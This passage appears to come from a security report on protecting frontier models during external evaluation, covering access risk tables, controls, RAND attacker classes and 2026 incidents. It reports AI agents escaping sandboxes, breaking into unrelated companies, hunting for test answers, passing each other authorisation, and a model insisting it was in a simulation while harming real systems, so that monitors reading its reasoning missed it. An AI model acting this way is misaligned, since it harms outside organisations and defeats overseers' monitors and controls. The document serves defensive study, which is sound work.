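| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable |
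| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |

Query access is rated high only for safety bypass, because the main way to get round a model's refusals is through the wording of requests. Safeguard testers are there to do exactly that, so the developer can't remove this risk without cancelling the test. It has to control what happens to the results instead.

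Query access gets a medium rating for theft because someone could distill the model from large numbers of its answers, and write access gets the same rating because someone could steal a copy whose safety training has already been undone. Read access to the internals, which the evaluator in this example hasn't requested, gets a high rating for theft.

Write access has four high ratings, more than query access, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type overall. Unlike a jailbreak, a change to the weights outlasts the session and affects everyone who later uses that version of the model. The same reasoning explains the ratings for persistence, since someone with leftover write access can keep altering the model, while the holder of a leftover query account can keep collecting answers.

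The write-access ratings don't distinguish between fine-tuning through an interface and editing the weights directly. An evaluator who sends training examples to a separate copy of the model has far less power than one who can change any file. The developer can reasonably lower some of the ratings for fine-tuning through an interface, as long as it records its reasons.

Entries marked "not applicable" also need checking. Hurel and colleagues mark access persistence this way for read access to the internals, yet an evaluator who keeps permission to read the weights after the test could still copy them. They do the same for credential compromise under environment and scaffolding, although they list credentials as part of that access type. A developer is safer treating both entries as "not yet assessed".

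### Finding the matching controls

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls. The table gives a selection.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs; protected hardware; environments that allow no export | Session logs; limits on API use; screening of staff; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
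| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | No competing use; no saving of answers for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | A limited testing period; an agreed way to report flaws | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access according to clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Prompt reports of dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
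| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving; secure places to handle it | Training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware keys; minimal privileges | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; a security assessment before access begins |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks; a closing checklist | End dates; a search for dormant accounts |

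The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. It shares the contractual controls and nearly all the procedural ones with the evaluator. The procedural exception is capability reconstruction, where the developer alone approves access and reviews queries. Shared tasks, such as closing an account, are the easiest to neglect because each side can assume the other has done them. The contract should name a person at each organisation for every shared task.

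For the chemistry questions, the developer would start with safety bypass, the only risk rated high, by agreeing with the evaluator on a testing period and on how to report any way around the safeguards. Limits on API use and a ban on saving answers for distillation would address theft, which is rated medium. An account that expires when the testing period ends would address persistence.

If an evaluator asks to fine-tune the model, the added controls are isolated fine-tuning, stricter vetting and closer checks that access has ended. The list of controls has no row for model manipulation, though this is one of the highest-rated risks of write access, so the developer has to devise controls for it. The developer can give the evaluator a separate copy on its own servers, keep that copy away from the release process, and delete it after the test. It can then compare the hash of the release version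 with that of the approved version to see whether an altered copy has reached customers by mistake.

### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA language model is a well-known reason for developers to worry about research access. In February 2023 Meta gave copies of the model to approved outside researchers. By March somebody had posted the complete model, including the weights, on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network where anyone could download it.

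Meta chose who would receive the model but could not keep it among them, because each recipient held a copy that they could pass on. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection, and classify it as accidental exposure. That classification fits Meta's part in the leak, but whoever posted the files probably did so deliberately, so a developer using the framework should also consider the case under model theft.

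In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for download under a licence. Most frontier developers want to keep their best models closed, so they can't solve the problem by publishing the weights. A promise to destroy data, one of RUSI's contractual controls, would have given Meta a legal claim against the leaker but would not have brought the files back. An environment that allowed no export would have made the leak much harder.

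The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against sending out copies of model weights, but much weaker evidence against deep access through an interface, because the researchers given access to LLaMA had the files themselves. The leak also involved a research release, whereas a confidential evaluation may involve only a handful of people under contract.

### The dispute over sufficient access

Developers also fear losses that don't involve copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who examines the filters will learn where they are weak, and that attackers could use the evaluator's notes if they leaked. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. An honest evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Supervising outside access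 also takes up staff time, and the staff may have little experience of it.

Evaluators reply that restricted access makes their findings unreliable. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators may also have to rely on claims from the developer that they cannot check. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not confirm this without seeing those results.

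An evaluator with weak access may miss a dangerous ability, or may overestimate one after a hurried test with little information about the model. An overestimate might lead a developer to delay a harmless product, so developers have their own reasons to want better-informed evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues describe how access limits what an audit can conclude, and propose four assurance levels that measure how much confidence the findings deserve. An audit at the lowest level, usually a few weeks of API access with limited internal information, can detect dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that take more sophisticated methods to bring out, or anything the company deliberately hides. At the next level, auditors have months of grey-box access, read internal documents and interview staff. They can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model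 they examined is the one customers use.

Better assurance also costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest level of assurance might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. Those sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a small evaluator could struggle to cover them without payment from the company it is judging. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Their account of what a short test can miss is still persuasive, because it follows from what the auditors can see.

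Charnock and colleagues believe AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This seems to conflict with RUSI's high ratings for write access, since AL2 includes fine-tuning. They differ partly because RUSI rates what an access type makes possible, while Charnock and colleagues assume safeguards such as interfaces, protected hardware and confidentiality agreements are in place. The remaining disagreement is about how well those safeguards work.

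There is little direct evidence on that question. The research showing that white-box methods find more problems used models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. There is also little evidence that evaluators' access has caused harm, though companies disclose few incidents.

The evidence supports offering AL2 through an interface when a new model is much more capable than the last. This gives the evaluator log-probabilities and fine-tuning, which address known weaknesses of query-only tests, without moving the weights. AL3 is harder to justify as routine access, but a developer could allow it on its own premises to settle a particular question, such as whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Giving evaluators more time is often the easiest improvement to justify because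 it exposes nothing new, though it may delay the release.

Developers can't always make up for one restriction by relaxing another. Access to log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short testing period because the evaluator needs fewer samples, but a large set of internal documents can't because nobody will have time to read it. Some backdoors will be very hard to find through queries even if the evaluator has all the training data.

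### What the EU Code asks of developers

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes duties on evaluators' access. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models become enforceable in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

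The chapter covers the most advanced models. Before releasing one, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory searched early and properly but could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, their access includes activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, whereas evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators need proper information security and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

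The duties continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so the Code doesn't require companies to send out copies of a model as Meta did.

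*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also bars signatories from retaliating against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering public safety. A company's disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They must describe the access that outside evaluators received, or have the evaluators describe it to the AI Office directly. They must also include any available evaluation reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why they chose those evaluators. A signatory that used no outside evaluators must justify not doing so.

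The Code doesn't specify how much access is adequate for a given test. Charnock and colleagues link their access levels to three standards in its text: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They read AL1 as the minimum but accept that others may interpret the Code differently. A developer that offers less than AL1 should expect to have to explain why.

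For RUSI, Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their query patterns to detect theft, but the Code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators have good reason to refuse, since test questions lose their value once a developer has seen them. The two sides can settle this in the contract before testing starts, for example by allowing only a few security staff to read the logs, and only after an alert. Without permission, the developer can still record which account connected, when, and how much data it received. These records would reveal an account collecting far more answers than its test required, but not the questions it sent.

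## Treating the tested model as an actor in the evaluation environment

Most threat models for evaluations list the evaluators, their logins and anyone who might steal those logins. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that the list should also include the model being tested. Their models broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests, and no human had told them to attack those organisations.

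### What evaluation infrastructure holds

A test environment contains several real assets, even when its companies and networks are fictional. The risk from each asset depends on whether a person or the tested model reaches it.

| Contents | Risk from people | Risk from the tested model | What the entry should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with reduced safeguards | Whoever takes over an account gets answers that customers can't | No filter stops a harmful action | The version, which safeguards are off, who approved this, and when it ends |
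| Credentials | An intruder can use them to enter other systems | The model can use any that it finds | What each one opens, and whether the sandbox can read it |
| Test questions and answers | A developer could train a model on them | The model can look for the answers instead of doing the task | Every place that holds a copy, including public ones |
| Unpublished findings | Readers learn a model's weak points | The model could learn how the test works | Who can read them, and until when they stay confidential |
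| Network links | An intruder can get in | The model can get out | Every destination, and when somebody last tested the link |

Developers reduce safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would also hide whether the model can hack. Without the filter, the environment alone has to contain the model.

RUSI's ratings cover some of these contents. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure, because a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods. They rate the servers and networks that run a model high for both stolen credentials and lingering access, and consider access to them the hardest to detect and revoke. These ratings concern human evaluators, so developers must add the table's third column themselves.

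### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident took place mainly in July 2026, during internal tests of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the model worked as agents that could take actions on a computer as well as write text. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

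The boundary between the sandboxes and the internet failed at a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The agents also used this service to leave messages for each other.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training runs, an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
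| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

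The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Others took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, agents gained full control of a research cluster, though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products.

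Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, adds that the agents had gained the ability to change the company's private source code. Hugging Face's investigators analysed about 17,600 logged events using a model run on their own hardware, so the stolen credentials in those logs did not leave the company again.

OpenAI's analysis shows how much the choice of test tasks mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. Many already had the right answer but wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had found it, so days of intrusion did not raise their scores.

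People at OpenAI had seen early signs, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests then resumed. A threat model that listed the agents as actors would have given the leaders a reason to ask what else the agents had been doing there.

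OpenAI later isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and moved riskier work to more isolated sandboxes. It designed the new network controls so that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning during reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

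OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the monitors may do less well against new kinds of behaviour. In another retrospective test, the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get reduced models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Evaluators could therefore keep more of these protections in tests that don't need them switched off.

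### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and found three incidents the next day. It notified its evaluation partner Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July it published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers 141,006 test runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

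That search missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and reports no further cases of similar severity.

| Model | Outside systems and data affected | How the run continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation, in four separate runs: credentials and several hundred rows of live data | The model recognised a real company and carried on |
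| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software ran on 15 systems, and the model reached a security company's infrastructure | The model kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | The model eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | The model had been unable to abort its task |

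All four incidents happened in environments that the same partner had built. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company had properly checked that the environment was isolated from the internet. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. For Opus 4.7, the partner had also given its fictional target the same name as a real company's website.

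In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developer intended. The models had received false information and, on this account, mistook real systems for simulated ones. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its view, and it now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

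This revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the record and edited the evidence it received. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

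A separate case further weakens the purely operational explanation. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. A misconfiguration did not cause this, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time. It has since ended that practice.

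A closed connection would have prevented all of these incidents, even with the same models. The threat model needs entries for both the operational failure and the models' behaviour, since a developer can fix the operational failure within days but may need months of training and research to fix the behaviour.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that detects and blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes.

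Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to several practices:

- By default, the sandbox has no internet access, and evaluators verify this before each evaluation.
- Evaluators keep the keys to the model's API outside the sandbox.
- They confirm that each task has a solution.
- They tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
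- A monitor that knows these limits watches every run and can end it.

Anthropic asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if a configuration error gives the model access, but a statement that it has none would then be false, and the model may become less likely to treat the rest of the environment as real.

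Checking that a task is solvable is part of test quality, and OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks show that it is also a security measure. However, the check can rule out some of the most informative tests, which have no known solution. Evaluators who want to keep such tasks can give the model an acceptable way to stop and report that it has failed.

These changes make escapes less likely but can't rule them out. During external testing of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

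Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights. Anthropic says it still overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties.

### Failures without an attacker

Hurel and colleagues divide the risks of outside access into three kinds. Adversarial exploitation is deliberate action by people, such as a competitor stealing a model. Unintentional compromise is a security or operational failure without malicious intent. Model misbehaviour is a model acting against its developer's intentions because of its training or architecture, rather than because of an outsider.

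Although their framework sets misbehaviour aside, they note that all three kinds can combine. This happened in Anthropic's four incidents, where people left a connection open and models misused it. Either failure alone would have done far less damage. At OpenAI, the models' behaviour played a larger part, but people had also left monitoring switched off and failed to pass on a warning. A case in which an attacker deliberately directs a model would still count as adversarial exploitation.

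A team that began its threat model by identifying attackers would have missed all of these incidents, since nobody was trying to steal or sabotage anything. It could conclude that few people would want to enter the test environment, because everything inside is fictional. The team also has to ask what the model could reach from inside, and what it might do there to complete its task.

Treating the model as an actor also adds outside organisations to the list of possible victims. In Anthropic's tests, the harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests and could not have prepared for them. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so a developer that considered only its own losses might accept weak isolation. The entry for each environment should therefore cover harm to outsiders and name someone with the authority to stop a run and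 the duty to warn them. The developer should also keep complete records of each run, because without them Anthropic could not have told two of its victims that anything had happened.

### Whether a model is an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating models as insiders, the category that security teams use for staff who misuse their access. The paper is a June memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, an American policy group. It concerns the US government and its contractors, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI developers.

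Pistillo and colleagues start from the official US definition of an insider as someone with authorised access who uses it in a way that causes harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Models now have authorised access to classified networks and sensitive documents. In research settings, they have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so insider programmes may not cover models at all. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, and may be greater while these programmes cover only people.

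The definition is the best part of the argument because it doesn't depend on whether a model has intentions. A clerk who carelessly publishes a secret file is an insider risk, and so is a model that does the same. The EU's Code of Practice already counts models that exfiltrate themselves or commit sabotage among the insider threats that signatories must guard against.

The evidence available in June was weaker. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't show that a model will do the same in ordinary use. The incidents disclosed in July and August partly filled this gap because they affected real systems. But they happened in exercises where models were told to attack something and safeguards were reduced, so they don't show how often a model would do this while writing an ordinary report.

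"Functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. An employee has access because the employer trusts them, whereas a sandboxed model is supposed to have almost no access. OpenAI's agents did most of their damage with access that nobody had given them, so they were more like intruders who started inside the building. The insider label better fits an AI agent that works on a developer's code with an employee's permissions.

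Models also differ from human insiders in scale. Human insiders vary and most are honest, whereas a model can run as thousands of copies with the same faults. All four of the Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's table attacked the same organisation. OpenAI's agents also pooled their discoveries, although a few refused to take part.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) treats misbehaving models and human insiders as separate threats and assesses each by means, motive and opportunity. For a model, evidence of motive includes tests that offer it a chance to misbehave, past cases of cheating in training, and studies of its inner workings. For people, it includes vetting and records of security violations. Both threats can lead to harms such as stolen weights or sabotaged research, but a team needs different evidence to judge each.

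This separation is more useful to a frontier developer. The register of access can list a model beside the staff, with the same columns for what it can read, use and change. But the model should have its own type of entry, with one for each version and setting, because the same model may be nearly harmless behind customer safeguards and dangerous in a cybersecurity test without them.

### Which insider measures carry over

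| Measure | Does it work for a model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Yes | Each run can have its own credentials, which expire when the task ends |
| Monitoring | Yes, with care | Software can record every action, but a model's written reasoning may be misleading |
| A second approver | Only if the approver is independent | Another copy of the model may make the same mistake |
| A way to report problems or refuse | Yes | A model that can stop has less reason to look for a way round an obstacle |
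| Suspension and investigation | Yes | Staff can stop every copy and rerun the model from any recorded point |
| Background vetting | No | A new model has no past conduct to check |
| Deterrence | No | A model has no job, money or freedom to lose |

Monitoring is potentially more thorough for models than for people, because a model's reasoning can be recorded and a person's thoughts can't. Yet when Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written so often that its environment was simulated that the monitors accepted this and found no real harm. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor should therefore check actions and network traffic against the permitted scope, whatever explanation the model gives.

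The second-approver rule fails in a similar way if one model approves another's work. One of OpenAI's agents recognised that it should not harm a real company's infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated the message as authorisation and resumed. Approval for actions that could affect outsiders has to come through a channel that the models can't write to.

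Vetting assumes that a person's history is a guide to their future conduct, but the history of a model's predecessors is a poor guide to how the model will behave. Anthropic found that the kind of biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident had generally become rarer across its released models, yet Mythos 5 did unusually badly in tests of the behaviours involved. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing each model under conditions like those of its actual job. This is the closest equivalent to vetting, though Anthropic's own tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

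Deterrence works on people partly because they know that somebody is watching, but the same knowledge can be counterproductive in a model. If training penalises whatever a monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion. Deterrence can still be useful for the people who configure a test environment, since contracts and legal penalties can give them a reason to check it.

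### Risk reports on internal use

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, often for weeks or months. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Outsiders know little about this internal use, and several laws now require developers to describe how they manage it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for precautions. Delaney and colleagues find the EU's position on internal use less clear, but signatories of its Code of Practice must describe how they use a model, including any use to build or test other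 models.

They recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover the model's abilities and permissions, how staff monitor it, and any misbehaviour they have observed. Information about human insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could help a disloyal employee. Much of the information about models could be public.

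Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers many of these topics, including weight security and sandboxing in training and evaluations. It makes a series of claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists reasons why these claims might be wrong. Developers can use the same structure in an internal threat model so that reviewers can challenge each claim separately.

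In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it shows that the absence of known incidents is weak evidence until somebody has searched the logs.

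### The November sandbox figures

Before releasing a model, Anthropic now tests how it behaves in a badly secured sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives a model routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

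These figures don't estimate how often models escape in practice. The weakened sandboxes offered a way out and a reason to take it, so a well-built sandbox should produce lower rates. On the other hand, evaluators run some tests thousands of times. Even if a better sandbox cut the chance of a model reaching outside to 3% per run, the chance that it did so at least once in 50 independent runs would be:

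1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic analysed other tests of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction of the effect is hard to guess. A model might behave better than usual when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and then harmed real systems.

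Simple precautions can make escapes rarer. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Evaluators can easily add the description and the reporting tool. They should still assume that a model will eventually find a gap, and keep anything valuable or belonging to others out of its reach.

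## Rating the attackers

A developer that has listed the routes to its weights still has to judge who could use those routes. A student and a foreign intelligence service may both want the weights, but only the intelligence service can spend a year and $10 million trying to get them. RAND's five operational capacities sort attacks by the attacker's resources, and its feasibility scores estimate how often each class would succeed. Both date from 2024, when an attacker's strength depended mostly on how many skilled people it could employ.

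### Five classes of operation

In the table, "infrastructure" means the servers, software and other equipment that an attacker already has before the operation starts.

| Class | Label | People | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
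| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
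| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several of them. A capable criminal group runs an OC2 operation when it gives a target low priority. A leading intelligence service routinely runs OC4 operations and reserves OC5 operations for a few targets. RAND estimates that the top countries can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A developer therefore has to estimate both an attacker's skill and how badly the attacker wants its weights.

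The budgets cover only the operation. An OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people comes to $100,000 each for a year's work, which would pay for little beyond salaries. Most of a state's advantage over a criminal group must come from what the state already owns, so a developer that compared only budgets would underrate the state.

RAND treats the classes as thresholds on a continuous scale, and each class can do everything the classes below it can. This is a deliberate simplification, and RAND advises readers to adjust it for attackers who don't fit.

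### Why insiders share a class with crime syndicates

An insider usually has far less money and expertise than a ten-person criminal team, but already has access. A senior researcher may already be able to do what the team would need months to achieve. For example, a judge called Linwei Ding's theft from Google disorganised and feeble, so it resembled OC1 in skill and spending, but his access put it in OC3.

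RAND groups syndicates and insiders in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. Each OC3 score represents whichever member of the class is best at that kind of attack, so together the scores describe an attacker with both a syndicate's equipment and an employee's access. Few real attackers have both, unless a syndicate recruits an employee. Experts thought that quite feasible, giving "bribes and cooperation" a 4 out of 5 for this class. A developer worried only about careless or disgruntled staff can use only the OC3 scores that apply to them.

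### The nine categories

The table counts the attack vectors in each category that are feasible for each class. A vector counts as feasible if its score is above 1, the threshold RAND uses to decide which protective measures each security level needs.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
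| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human intelligence (working through people) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
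| Total | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

The number of feasible vectors rises most between OC2 and OC3, where it nearly doubles. A developer preparing only for lone attackers can postpone most work on bribery, eavesdropping and physical security, but preparing for OC3 means addressing all nine categories at once. Protecting credentials is worthwhile at every stage because even amateurs have a realistic chance of succeeding with all four vectors in that category.

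Nine vectors are feasible only for states. (RAND counts eight in its text, perhaps leaving out a military takeover, which is feasible only for OC5 in its table.) This count understates states' advantage over criminals, because states are also more likely to succeed with most of the vectors that criminals can use.

### How experts produced the scores

RAND interviewed six information security specialists from national security agencies, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class from 1 to 5. The researchers then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person.

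The researchers looked for what they call a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments rather than numbers. They disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class could not do something its members had already done several times. This rule probably raised more scores than it lowered, since a lack of known attacks can't disprove a claim that a class could carry one out.

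Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This made good use of their time, but a score may have gone unchallenged because everybody accepted it or because few people examined it. The scores for insiders deserve particular caution, since only two of the 32 experts specialised in insiders.

### What a score means

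A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%.

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protection, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels. If a vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. Attacks on a frontier developer with stronger protection should be less likely to succeed than the table indicates, at least where that protection addresses the vector.

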